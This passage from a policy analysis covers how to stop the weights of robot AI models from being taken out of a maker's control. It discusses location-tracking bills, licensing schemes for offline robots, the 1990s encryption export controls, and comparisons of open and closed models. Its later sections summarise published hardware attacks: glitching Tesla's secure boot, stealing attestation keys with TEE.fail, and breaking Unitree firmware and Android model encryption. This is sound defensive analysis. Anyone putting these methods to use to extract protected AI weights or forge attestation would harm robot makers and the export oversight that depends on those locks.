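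Location signals seem technically feasible. Ansari rates software that times messages as feasible in the near term and cites an estimate that setting up and maintaining a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports a demonstration on H100s. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that NVIDIA staff had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

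The bill had not become law by 9 December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, and that the last senator whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December. Both parties' criticism of NVIDIA's chief executive then increased support for the package, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026).

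As introduced, the bill would probably not cover a Jetson Thor. US rules score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. For chips not designed or marketed for data centres, controls begin at a score of 4,800. NVIDIA advertises 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations per second for the Thor, but half of that depends on a shortcut called sparsity, which the rules do not count. The Thor's score is therefore about 1,035 × 4 = 4,140. A successor 16% faster would reach the threshold.

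Location verification also does less than a lock on the weights. The bill must not be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill. A chip that reported from the wrong country would keep running while officials investigated. Ansari describes a stronger proposal, region locking, which disables a chip if nobody can verify its location. This would rarely interrupt legitimate work in a data centre with a permanent connection, but a robot would stop whenever its network failed.

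### A 30-day licence in a warehouse

The Chilean firm's robot works 16 hours a day without a network. At delivery, a technician completes the attestation by USB stick and installs a 30-day licence. On day 20, the technician collects a renewal request from the robot, takes it to a computer with internet access and sends it to the maker's server, which checks the software fingerprint and issues a new licence valid until day 50. If the technician is ill or the server is down, ten days remain to try again before the first licence expires.

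With this schedule, the robot's licence always has between 10 and 30 days left, and the maker cannot cancel those days. If the firm sold the robot to an army the day after a renewal, the army could use it for 29 days of a six-week operation. A seven-day licence would reduce that to six days at most, but someone would have to visit the robot every week, and missing a visit because of a public holiday could stop the warehouse. The maker could offer longer licences to customers it knows well and shorter ones to new dealers.

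The licence might also run out while the robot is carrying a 20 kg crate. For AI chips, Ansari describes an "offline licensing" scheme in which an expired chip falls back to 1% of its performance. That would be a bad rule for a robot. At 1% speed, π0's measured cycle of 246 milliseconds on a Jetson Thor would take almost 25 seconds. The robot would move for two and a half seconds, then stop for about 22 seconds with the crate in the air before moving again. Each movement would be based on a camera image at least 25 seconds old.

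Shutting the model off the moment the licence expires would be little better. The arms might hold the crate if they have brakes, but the robot could block an aisle, and a humanoid might fall over. The maker should instead have the robot check before each job that the licence will last until the job is done. If a delivery takes 15 minutes and the licence has 10 minutes left, the robot should not pick up the crate.

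Some licences will still lapse during a job, for example because the clock's battery fails. The TEE could then allow ten more minutes for the robot to put the crate down at the nearest marked spot and drive to a parking bay. It would have to record the time used, because otherwise the owner could get another ten minutes by restarting the robot. Braking, balance and the emergency stop should run on separate software that needs no licence. An owner could keep using that software after the licence expired, but it couldn't make the robot pick up crates.

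### What attestation cannot prove

Attestation identifies the software a robot has started but, as Kiri and colleagues stress, does not guarantee what the device computes afterwards. VECODI therefore adds a "proof of execution", in which the TEE signs a statement that a particular program ran to the end with a particular model and produced a particular result. After an accident, this proof could help establish whether the maker's model issued the command that injured someone. It wouldn't show what the robot was working on, because the same approved model can load a lorry with medicine or ammunition, and the signed reports could look the same.

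Records of the robot's instructions would help a little. Vinjam and Narukulla propose that a device sign a certificate for every answer, containing the time, the model's identity and fingerprints of the request and the response. If the Chilean firm later showed an inspector its instructions, the inspector could confirm that they were genuine. But an instruction to move 40 crates to bay 4 doesn't reveal what is in them. The robot's cameras might, if the maker added software to detect and report weapons. Many customers would consider that spying, and the software would make mistakes.

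Attestation also does not identify the user. A maker can require the operator to insert a smart card, but that only proves that someone has the card. A firm that secretly resells the robot can hand over the card too and keep sending the renewal requests.

Fine-tuning makes it harder to verify even which software is running. If the approved list contains only the original weights, customers can't teach the robot new tasks. The maker could let them fine-tune the model inside the TEE, which would keep the weights secret. Attestation would then show that an approved program had trained an approved model, but the maker would need to see the training data to know what the customer had taught it.

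For these reasons, a maker or government that cares about end use still has to investigate the customer. It could ask for delivery records at each renewal, or send an inspector to the warehouse. A working lock would give the customer a reason to cooperate, because a firm that turned the inspector away would lose the use of the model within 30 days.

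## The case that shipped weights cannot be contained, and the encryption precedent

A single leak can put a model's weights in circulation permanently, so a lock or licence has to hold for every customer. Sceptics conclude that nobody can contain a model that ships in thousands of robots. If each customer has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking a readable copy, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, with 50 trusted testers. With 5,000 customers, it is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The 0.1% figure is illustrative, and a strong lock would lower it, but if someone published a way to break the lock, the chance would rise for every robot of that type at once.

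A buyer may not even need a leak to get a model's weights. When Physical Intelligence released the code and weights of π0, it said it wanted anyone to be able to fine-tune the model for their own robots. Xu and colleagues counted 174,582 downloads of just one version of its successor, π0.5, by 26 September 2026, and no government can recall those files.

Sceptics also object that controls mainly burden the companies that obey them, because a buyer who expects to be refused can download an open model or order from a country without such controls.

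### Gomes's proposal to govern hardware

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes this case for AI models in general. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District and writes mainly about countries that cannot train large models themselves. Open weights let these countries use AI without sending their data to a foreign cloud company. Gomes argues that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unmonitored copies, so officials see less than before. Gomes writes that weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges". In Gomes's view, controls under the Wassenaar Arrangement have worked reasonably well for physical goods, but the United States failed to contain encryption software in the 1990s.

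The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The smuggling shows that some buyers evade hardware controls, and the survey suggests that staff ignore workplace bans, but neither shows what happens when a government restricts weights. Gomes also accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and claims only that displacement may cancel the gain.

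Gomes would build the controls into AI chips instead. A tamper-proof security processor on each new chip would check how the owner uses the chip. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs, and the most capable models would run only on approved machines, so nobody could make extra copies. Each chip would also have to report regularly that its use complied with the rules, or lose some performance. Several parties would have to sign any order to disable chips, so no single government could switch off another country's machines.

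This plan suits data centres better than robots. The rule against extra copies would cover only models trained with about as much computing as today's most advanced ones, and π0 took thousands of times less. Gomes expects old chips without the security processor to matter less as owners replace them. That is plausible for models that need the newest hardware. But π0 can run on a gaming graphics card that people already own, and the same card will still run it in ten years if the card lasts that long.

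### Encryption as a munition

In the early 1990s the United States regulated strong encryption as a weapon. It was on the Munitions List along with tanks and missiles, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department.

Encryption software scrambles a message with a secret key, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys an attacker has to try. From 1992 the State Department quickly approved exports of mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits, which allow about 1.1 trillion possible keys. American companies therefore made two versions of their products. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys abroad. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used about 120 workstations to break one message from the international version in eight days.

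By then strong encryption was already abroad. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released PGP, a free email encryption program, in June 1991, and copies soon spread over the internet. US officials opened a criminal investigation in 1993 and dropped it in January 1996 without bringing charges. The rules covered code on a disk but not in a printed book. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and two years later European volunteers scanned a printed copy of a newer version and put the working program online. Nobody would try this with π0, because its weights would fill more than two million pages at 5,000 characters a page and two characters per byte.

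Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court after officials told Bernstein to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence before publishing an encryption program online. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and she later struck down the licensing rules as they applied to Bernstein's code. A panel of the federal appeals court in California agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one, objecting that officials had almost unlimited discretion to block publication in advance. The panel stressed that it was not treating all software as speech. That September the court withdrew the decision to hear the case again, but the government then changed its rules and the rehearing never took place. A judge dismissed the case in 2003.

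Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code online for a course. In April 2000 another federal appeals court held in his case that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the export rules, and said that national security could sometimes outweigh the right to publish.

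These rulings would help someone who publishes the source code of a robot's control program. They would help less with weights, because nobody can read billions of numbers to learn how the model works. A court could treat weights like a compiled program, which the Bernstein panel did not rule on. A developer who publishes weights for other researchers to study would have a better First Amendment argument than a company that sells robots with secret weights, since that company isn't trying to publish anything.

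### From licences to reports

In November 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. In his order, he said that the government controlled encryption software because of what it does, not because of the information it contains. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop systems that would let the authorities recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost about $250,000.

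In January 2000 the Commerce Department dropped most of its limits on encryption exports. After one technical review, companies could sell encryption of any strength to private customers in almost every country, and retail products to foreign governments too. Anyone could publish encryption source code online after telling the government where to find it.

Officials had several reasons to relax the rules. Online shopping and banking needed strong encryption, and the government might have lost the Bernstein case. American companies were also losing foreign sales, and foreign suppliers were ready to replace them. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

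Some export controls on encryption remain, but a phone or browser sold to the general public can be exported without a licence to all but a few embargoed countries. Makers of some other encryption products send BIS a yearly list of those products. For certain items, such as powerful network equipment, they must request a classification and wait 30 days, and some must report their sales twice a year. Since 2021, people who publish code for standard encryption have not had to notify BIS.

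### What the encryption controls delayed

Whether the encryption controls failed, as sceptics usually say, depends on what the controls were meant to do. They didn't keep strong encryption from anyone willing to look for PGP, but they delayed its arrival in ordinary products by several years, because most people used whatever came with their browser. Even many Americans used Netscape's weak international version because it was less trouble to download. Lotus sold foreign customers an office program with 64-bit keys but arranged for the US National Security Agency to receive 24 bits of each key, leaving it only 40 to guess.

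Controls on robot weights might have a similar effect. The history of PGP is discouraging for a government that wants to stop one well-funded army from obtaining a particular model, but the browsers are a more useful precedent if the goal is to keep the best models out of most cheap robots for a few years.

The weakened products created risks long after the rules changed. Website operators kept support for export-grade encryption so that old browsers could connect. In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack that made modern browsers and servers use these weak keys. About a third of secure websites were vulnerable, and an attacker could break a key within hours for roughly $100 of rented computing. Americans were exposed too, although the rules were meant to weaken only foreign products.

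Supporters of weight controls can answer that robots do not have this problem in the same form. Two computers need a shared encryption method to communicate, so a weak product abroad can weaken a strong one at home. A foreign robot with an inferior AI model performs worse, but it does not make an American robot less secure. A remote off switch is a closer parallel, because a government that requires one in exported robots may leave the same entry point in robots at home.

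### How a policy differs from a cipher

The two technologies also differ in how useful a copy is. A published cipher, the method an encryption program uses, works at full strength on any computer, while a robot policy needs a suitable body and usually training data from that body. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five open robot models and three closed general AI models on real robots in homes, offices, factories and other places. The robot models had training data from the type of robot they controlled, but none for the particular task. No system completed more than 13% of its attempts in any of six task categories.

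The team then fine-tuned the open robot models on 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded on the same robot in the same place. After this training, π0.5 completed 93.6% of its attempts with a pair of arms, but none of the five models completed any of five tasks on a Unitree G1 humanoid. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) fine-tuned the small open model SmolVLA on 320 recordings of a single task on a cheap hobby arm, and it succeeded about half the time.

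Supporters of control argue that a government that cannot stop the file from spreading can still restrict the robot or the recordings made with it. Sceptics can reply that a buyer with an ordinary commercial robot can record their own demonstrations, which took about an hour per task for the real robots in *RoboDojo* (2026). Someone who extracts weights from a robot on sale can use them even more easily by buying another robot of the same model, because the policy already fits its joints and cameras.

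Unlike a cipher, a robot policy also works less well in unfamiliar surroundings. In *RoboDojo*'s simulated tests, π0.5 scored 20.9 out of 100 in familiar scenes but only 5.8 when the testers changed the lighting, background, clutter and objects. Supporters of control can therefore argue that a leaked policy will work poorly for many of the people who obtain it, but makers are working hard to fix this problem because lawful customers have it too.

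Secrecy is another difference. Cryptographers design a good cipher to stay secure when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Publishing the cipher helps, because outsiders can find mistakes. The developer of a robot model gains no such protection from publishing it, and keeping it secret may give its owner an advantage until rivals have one as good. Supporters of controls can add that the US government tried to restrict encryption methods that anyone could read about in a library, whereas outsiders have never seen the weights of a closed robot model.

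RC4, a cipher from that period, is a closer parallel to a closed policy. The American company RSA kept it secret from 1987 while selling software that contained it. In September 1994 someone posted the method anonymously to a mailing list, and other programmers were soon using it. Sceptics can point to the leak, but supporters can reply that the secret lasted seven years, which would cover several generations of robot models. RC4 was small enough to describe in a short email, and it had few early customers compared with the market for household robots.

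Another argument for control is that robot models may become obsolete faster than ciphers. AES, a cipher that the US government adopted in 2001, is still in wide use, but a robot model from two years ago may be obsolete. Delaying a model's spread for two years could therefore achieve most of what a government wants, but only if outsiders cannot obtain something just as good in the meantime.

### The open models available in late 2026

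Many open models are already available. Xu and colleagues tested models ranging in size from SmolVLA (0.45 billion parameters) to RIPT-VLA (8 billion). NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 has 3.1 billion, π0.5 has 4.1 billion, and MolmoAct2, from the Allen Institute for AI, has 5.4 billion. Chinese releases include X-VLA (0.9 billion) and InternVLA-A1.5 (2.7 billion), and the companies Galaxea, Xiaomi and Ant Group have also published models.

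Models described as "open" are sometimes incomplete or restricted. Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)* notes that Physical Intelligence did not release some components of π0.5, including the one that predicts the next step of a longer task. The model's licence is also unclear. The documentation of LeRobot, Hugging Face's software library for robots, gives it as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model for any purpose. But Hugging Face labels the weights with the licence for Gemma, the model π0.5 builds on, and that licence forbids certain uses. SmolVLA comes under Apache 2.0, while AgiBot released its GO-1 model for non-commercial use only. An army that has the file can ignore such terms, though they may deter companies.

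The fine-tuning tests by Nguyen and colleagues allow a direct comparison of five recent models. Each percentage is the average success rate over five tasks, with 25 attempts at each.

| Model | Developer | SO-101 (cheap single arm) | Franka (research arm) | YAM (two arms) | Unitree G1 (humanoid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Physical Intelligence, US | 77.6% | 84.0% | 93.6% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | NVIDIA, US | 82.4% | 42.4% | 20.0% | 0% |
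| MolmoAct2 | Allen Institute for AI, US | 59.2% | 54.4% | 49.6% | 0% |
| G0.5 | Galaxea, China | 40.0% | 16.0% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | Ant Group, China | 36.8% | 40.8% | 30.4% | 0% |

The testers stopped GR00T and LingBot-VLA early on one two-armed task each for safety reasons, and counted the remaining attempts as failures. The tasks also differed from robot to robot, so the table cannot show which robot is easiest to control. G0.5 came second on the two-armed tasks, so a buyer who could not get American models would have a serious alternative for that kind of work. In *RoboDojo*'s simulated tests in July 2026, the Chinese company Tencent's Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA came first with an average success rate of 8.8%, ahead of π0.5 at 6.9%. Human operators reached 76%.

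Easier tests make the models look more alike. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found a difference of 1.58 points between the open models it compared under clean conditions, and much larger differences when conditions or instructions changed. LeRobot's version of π0.5 succeeds in 97.5% of attempts on LIBERO, but π0.5 succeeded in 12.8% in *RoboDojo*'s real-robot tests. An official who used LIBERO to judge whether a closed model was better than the open ones would probably find no difference.

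### The gap to closed models

A control on closed weights can protect only the capabilities that open weights lack, and nobody has measured that difference well. *RoboDojo* requires developers to publish a model's weights before it will list a verified result, which excludes closed models. Nguyen and colleagues did not test any closed robot policies.

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from a developer, Google DeepMind. In June 2025 it fine-tuned its first On-Device model for seven dexterous tasks, such as zipping a lunch box, with fewer than 100 examples. The model succeeded about 68% of the time, against about 53% for the best earlier on-device model, which the company did not name. If that earlier model was open, DeepMind's lead over open models was about 15 percentage points.

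A gap of that size may matter less if the weaker model can try twice. If its failures are independent, it succeeds at least once in 1 − 0.47² = 78% of cases, better than one attempt by the stronger model. In practice, a robot often fails twice for the same reason, and some tasks allow only one attempt. The weaker robot would also be slower.

Google DeepMind has since improved on its first on-device model. It reports a final success rate of 75.6% for On-Device 2 on the Dexmate robot, compared with 33.3% for the first version, and 53.3% compared with 6.7% on the SO-101 arm. GR00T, an open model, scored 82.4% on the same type of arm, but the tasks and training data were different, so its higher score does not show that it is better.

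The gap may be larger for tasks that a robot has not practised. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model from Physical Intelligence that can use an espresso machine about as well as specialised models, without extra training for that task. The paper also reports that the model folded a T-shirt on a robot for which it had no laundry training, and matched the first attempts of expert human operators. Open models did poorly at unfamiliar tasks in *RoboColosseum*, though no one has tested π0.7 under the same conditions. π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, and its largest part began as a public 4-billion-parameter Google model. The company's advantage therefore comes mostly from its robot data and training methods, which a buyer could not recreate from the public model alone.

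Open developers have caught up quickly before. Google DeepMind announced RT-2, an early VLA, in July 2023 and kept its weights private. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes how the open models Octo and OpenVLA followed. In June 2024, less than a year after RT-2 was announced, OpenVLA's developers reported that their model beat RT-2-X, a later closed version of RT-2 with nearly eight times as many parameters, by 16.5 percentage points across 29 tasks.

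It is harder to say whether the gap is closing now. Physical Intelligence published π0 about three months after announcing it and π0.5 after about five. But *openpi*, its collection of released models, does not include π0.6, announced in November 2025, or π0.7, from April 2026. *OpenPIE-0.6* is an outside reconstruction of π0.6 with its own weights, but rebuilding a model's structure does not reproduce its training data. If other leading developers also stop publishing their best models, the gap could grow even as open models improve.

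General AI models complicate the comparison because they can now control robots directly. In 901 paired tests by Nguyen and colleagues, closed general models got an average of 5.3 percentage points further through the task than open robot policies. Claude Opus 5.5 led by 12.1 points and GPT-6 Astra by 11.0, but Grok 4.7 trailed by 7.5. These models run on their developers' servers, so controls on shipped weights would not affect them. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) reports that open general models, connected to robots through the team's own software, outperformed closed ones on *RoboDojo*. Some of that advantage may come from the software, which other teams could use with closed models.

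A control on closed weights probably protects a lead of months, perhaps a year, on tasks that a buyer can demonstrate to the robot. It may protect a longer lead on unfamiliar tasks, but the best evidence for that comes from Physical Intelligence's tests of its own model, π0.7.

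## Can weights be extracted from a robot in someone's hands?

A lead of a few months is worth protecting only if the protection works. Supporters of the five positions disagree about whether it works because they disagree on three factual questions: whether someone who has a robot can extract its weights, whether they can use a copy for something else, and how well governments have controlled dual-use drones, a comparable product. Extraction matters most to supporters of device locks. If an ordinary buyer can read the weights off a robot, encrypting them achieves little, and a licence that ties a model to one machine depends entirely on the buyer's promise.

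The main published experiments concern phones, cars, servers and the system software of Unitree robots. None of them involved taking a large policy from a robot whose maker had tried to protect it, so any answer for such robots is an inference.

### Three kinds of attacker

Oesch, Weber and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States argue in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) that a security claim should state the attacker's resources, including time, equipment and the number of captured devices. Their paper covers AI on all kinds of small devices.

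A curious owner has one robot, a laptop, tools worth a few hundred euros and whatever others have published online. A competitor with a laboratory can buy several robots and hire specialists for months. The specialists can measure a chip's power use, which may reveal its keys, or disturb the chip so that it makes a mistake. A state can do the same with dozens of robots, and it can also open the chips and put microscopic probes on their wiring.

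All three have an advantage over someone who attacks a data centre from outside. A remote attacker has to get past staff who may notice the attempt, cut the connection and fix the flaw. The Bavarian factory that bought a G2 could spend a year taking it apart without AgiBot knowing. An attacker who destroys one robot can also buy another just like it. heise online's *39C3* quotes researchers who say Unitree has sold over 50,000 of its G1 humanoids. A method that works on one will probably work on most of the others, so one success can make up for many failures.

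### Models in Android apps

The largest study of model theft from customers' devices, *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran a machine-learning model on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) did not encrypt the model, so anyone could copy it out of the app's files. The team then ran apps that did encrypt their models and recovered readable copies from 66% of them. They deliberately used simple tools, so a more skilled attacker could have recovered more.

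Encryption failed because an app has to decrypt its model before using it, and the phone's owner could then read the model from memory. Many apps also used models from the same few suppliers, and 18 recovered models accounted for 347 apps. A company that supplies one policy to many robot makers would face a similar risk, since the least careful maker could expose the policy for all of them.

Researchers have since proposed many defences. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 peer-reviewed works from 2019 to 2025. About half of the defences were meant to stop theft of the model, while about a quarter of the attacks aimed to steal it. These figures count papers, so they don't show whether manufacturers use the defences.

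Like the phones, a locked Jetson computer has a basic weakness, which is that it keeps the decrypted weights in ordinary memory. But a phone's owner can often gain full control of the phone, while the owner of a locked robot has to defeat secure boot first.

### Tesla's Autopilot computer

Researchers have defeated secure boot on a Tesla's on-board computer. A Tesla resembles a robot in that it is mass-produced and uses neural networks to interpret camera images and help drive the car. Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023) summarises the attack, which a team from the Technical University of Berlin presented in December 2023. The team gained full control of the system by disturbing the chip's power supply. They extracted program code, user data and the unique key that identifies that computer to Tesla's servers. Their tools cost about €600, according to press reports. The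 summary does not mention the driving models among the things they took.

Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, in *Glitching AP4*, later repeated the attack on the computer that Tesla introduced in 2023. It worked 292 times in 60,083 attempts, or about once in 206. Their equipment made 33 attempts per second, so the attack succeeded about every six seconds. They tested only one chip, and others might resist for longer. Tesla had added no defence against this kind of attack between the two generations.

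The newer computer protects its weights better than a robot maker can with a Jetson Thor. The car stores the weights encrypted, gets the key from Tesla's servers and decrypts them only inside memory reserved for the neural-network processor. Even so, Kühnapfel and colleagues list the key to the weights among the secrets an attacker can extract, though they do not show a decrypted model.

The same work also gives supporters of device locks some encouragement. The chip's root keys seemed safe, apparently because the hardware can use them without copying them into memory, whereas the key to the weights passed through a processor's memory. Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend keeping keys in protected hardware slots whenever possible, and they expect such systems to become harder for outsiders to analyse. A robot maker that followed this advice would remove the weakness that exposed Tesla's key,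 though an attacker might find another.

### Memory attacks on servers

The TEEs in recent servers protect data partly by encrypting whatever the processor sends to memory. In 2025 researchers published three attacks that broke this protection by placing a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module.

One attack, Battering RAM, used a board that cost less than €50 and worked on both Intel and AMD servers, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, puts the cost of Battering RAM and a second attack, WireTap, at $50 to $1,000. Both worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. The third attack, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), extended the method to the newer DDR5. The researchers built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000.

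TEE.fail is the most worrying of the three for device locks, because Chuang and colleagues stole the keys that fully updated servers use to sign attestation reports. With a stolen key, the team could make an unprotected computer look like a genuine TEE. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check for protected GPUs while running the work without any protection. Someone who extracted the signing key from the Chilean warehouse robot could use it to answer the maker's server from an ordinary PC. The report would appear to come from an approved robot, so the server would release the key to the weights.

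Intel does not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public list of security flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM, because its memory encryption was never meant to stop such physical attacks. Intel (2025) recommends an additional integrity check on its newer processors, which helps against attacks like Battering RAM. But Chuang and colleagues attacked these newer processors by observing memory traffic, and Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the encryption on existing chips with an update. Some server users now check that a machine is in a data centre they trust, but a robot maker can't rely on that check when the robot is in a stranger's warehouse.

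Battering RAM also weakens Ansari's argument that hardware only has to reveal tampering afterwards. KU Leuven reports that an attacker can carry it out without leaving a trace, so an inspector might find nothing wrong.

These results do not transfer directly to robots. Server memory usually comes in modules that plug into slots, while a Jetson's memory chips are soldered in place, so attaching equipment to them would take more skill and money. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) notes that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system. A server's operator already has that control, but the owner of a locked robot does not. Someone who gains control of Linux on a Thor can read the weights directly, without attacking the memory chips. The server attacks will matter more for robots once robot makers can buy a chip that keeps the GPU's memory secret from Linux.

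Oesch and colleagues cite CLKSCREW, an older attack that broke one version of TrustZone, the TEE on Jetson computers, by misusing the processor's power-management controls. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, at least one attack, HyperTheft in 2024, extracted model weights by observing how encrypted memory changed.

### Unitree's robots

The security of Unitree's robots has received more public scrutiny than that of most competitors. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) of the robot-security company Alias Robotics took apart a G1 and copied its complete file system, but withheld the method of gaining access.

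Unitree encrypted the G1's configuration files in two layers. One layer used the same key on every G1, and Mayoral-Vilches found that key in less than 0.02 seconds. The other layer depended on the serial numbers of the robot's parts and remained unbroken. Mayoral-Vilches says it protects the files from anyone who lacks the robot or access to its running memory. A buyer has the robot and may also be able to access its memory.

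In *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), Huang, Li and colleagues examined the Go2, a smaller robot dog. They copied all the storage on its main computer, including the programs that control the robot, without authenticating. They could also write altered software back. Hackaday's *Unitree GO-M8018-6 Motor Reverse Engineering* (May 2026) described similar work on a single Unitree motor. Unitree had removed the markings from the chips and encrypted the firmware. The engineer identified the chips with the help of an X-ray machine and decrypted the firmware with a key recovered from the motor itself.

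Unitree's other protections had similar problems. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, warned in February that attackers could obtain the key material protecting Unitree's firmware updates, apparently for every model then on sale. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports two ways to take full control of a G1, one of which starts over Bluetooth and reaches the computer that controls walking. In a December 2025 talk at the Chaos Computer Club's congress, researchers described how they altered the G1's programs and unlocked movements that Unitree's firmware had disabled on cheaper versions.

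None of these researchers reports finding or copying a policy's weights. If Unitree stored a walking policy unencrypted on the main computer, a complete copy of the storage would include it. A VLA might be stored elsewhere, because the Go2 can carry a separate NVIDIA Orin computer for demanding AI work. Huang and colleagues copied the main board's storage. Unitree also sells to developers who want access to their robots, so its products are a poor guide to how well a determined maker could lock a robot.

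### How close the evidence comes to a robot with a VLA

| Device | What researchers obtained | Equipment | Did they obtain a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android phones | Readable models from 66% of protected apps | Simple software | Yes, but small ones |
| Tesla's Autopilot computer | Full control, program code and several keys | About €600 for the 2023 attack | They list the key to the weights as extractable but show no decrypted model |
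| Intel and AMD servers | Attestation keys and protected data | Under €50 to $1,000 | Not in the three memory attacks of 2025 |
| Unitree G1 and Go2 | Complete file system (G1) and main computer's storage (Go2) | Method withheld for the G1; a USB connection for the Go2 | None reported |

Tesla's computer provides the best evidence about well-protected robots, because it runs large neural networks that the company tried hard to hide. The phone study shows what happens when decrypted models sit in memory that the owner can read. The server attacks are mainly relevant to future designs. The Unitree studies show that one of the biggest robot makers was still making basic mistakes in 2025 and 2026.

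Researchers have mostly studied attacks that make a robot misbehave, for example by tricking its cameras. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts 58 attacks published by mid-August 2026 into 12 categories, based on where an attacker first gets into the system. None of the categories is for reading weights out of a robot's hardware. One likely reason weight extraction has received less study is that researchers can download good policies for free, and few companies have sold robots with a valuable closed policy on board.

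### When the base model is public

An attacker may not need to recover every weight. Small devices have little protected memory, so some designs hide only part of a model. DarkneTZ, for instance, runs selected layers in TrustZone and leaves the rest outside. The designers assumed that the exposed layers would be of limited use without the hidden ones.

*TEESlice* (2024) shows why this fails if the private model began as a public one. Fine-tuning often changes the weights only slightly, so an attacker who has the public model already has a good approximation of the hidden layers. Under the best earlier defence, stolen copies were 3.85 times as accurate as copies made only from the model's outputs. *TEESlice*'s own design reduced this to 1.32 times. It keeps the public and private parts of the model separate from the start of training, so that the TEE can hide everything the owner added. The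 tests used image classifiers, which are much smaller than a VLA and do a simpler job.

The finding matters for robots because many of their models, including π0, π0.7 and On-Device 2, are built on public ones. If a maker fine-tuned such a model and hid a tenth of its layers, an attacker could replace those layers with the public model's and repair the result with a modest amount of robot data. Nobody has tested how well this would work for a VLA. A hidden action part would probably be harder to replace, because developers usually train it from scratch on robot data.

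A robot maker could adopt the remedy from *TEESlice* by leaving the public language model unchanged and putting everything private in the action part. For a model like π0, that would mean hiding 300 million of 2.7 billion parameters. But the maker could then not adapt the language model to the robot's cameras and tasks, which might make the robot less capable. The action part would also be too slow in TrustZone without a GPU, so this remedy won't be practical until a better chip is available.

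### What makes extraction more expensive

Giving each robot its own key is inexpensive, and it stops someone who extracts one robot's key from using it to unlock another's files or impersonate the whole fleet. It does much less to protect the weights, because every robot of that type usually runs the same model and a thief needs only one copy. Makers could instead alter the weights so that they work only with a secret stored on the original device. Oesch and colleagues note that other researchers recovered key information from one such scheme, HPNN, without reading the key itself.

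Stronger memory encryption would make attacks like TEE.fail harder. The encryption on current servers always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, so an observer can recognise repeated values. Intel's earlier TEE for PCs avoided this, but could protect only 512 MB. π0 would not fit, since it takes up about 1.35 GB at 4 bits per weight, but its action part, at about 150 MB, would. Protecting several gigabytes as thoroughly, and fast enough to control a robot, is still a research problem.

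Designers need a different defence against a competitor who measures the chip's power use. They can split each secret value into random pieces so that no single measurement reveals it. Oesch and colleagues cite neural-network circuits in which this splitting raised the product of chip area and delay by a factor of 4.7 to 5.4. A robot maker that already struggles to get enough plans per second from a Thor would find that increase hard to accept.

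Some chips can also erase their keys when sensors detect tampering. Card payment terminals do this if someone opens them, but a shop can replace a terminal much more easily than a factory can replace a robot. Robots also fall over, overheat and run out of power, any of which might cause a false alarm. Oesch and colleagues add that an attacker could trigger the alarm on purpose to shut a device down. The G1's main circuit board sits behind its chest plate, next to a cooling fan, so a sensor on the plate would also wipe the keys whenever a technician changed the fan. The maker would do better to seal only the module that holds the processor and memory.

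Keeping part of the model on a server protects that part from all of these attacks, but the robot then depends on its network.

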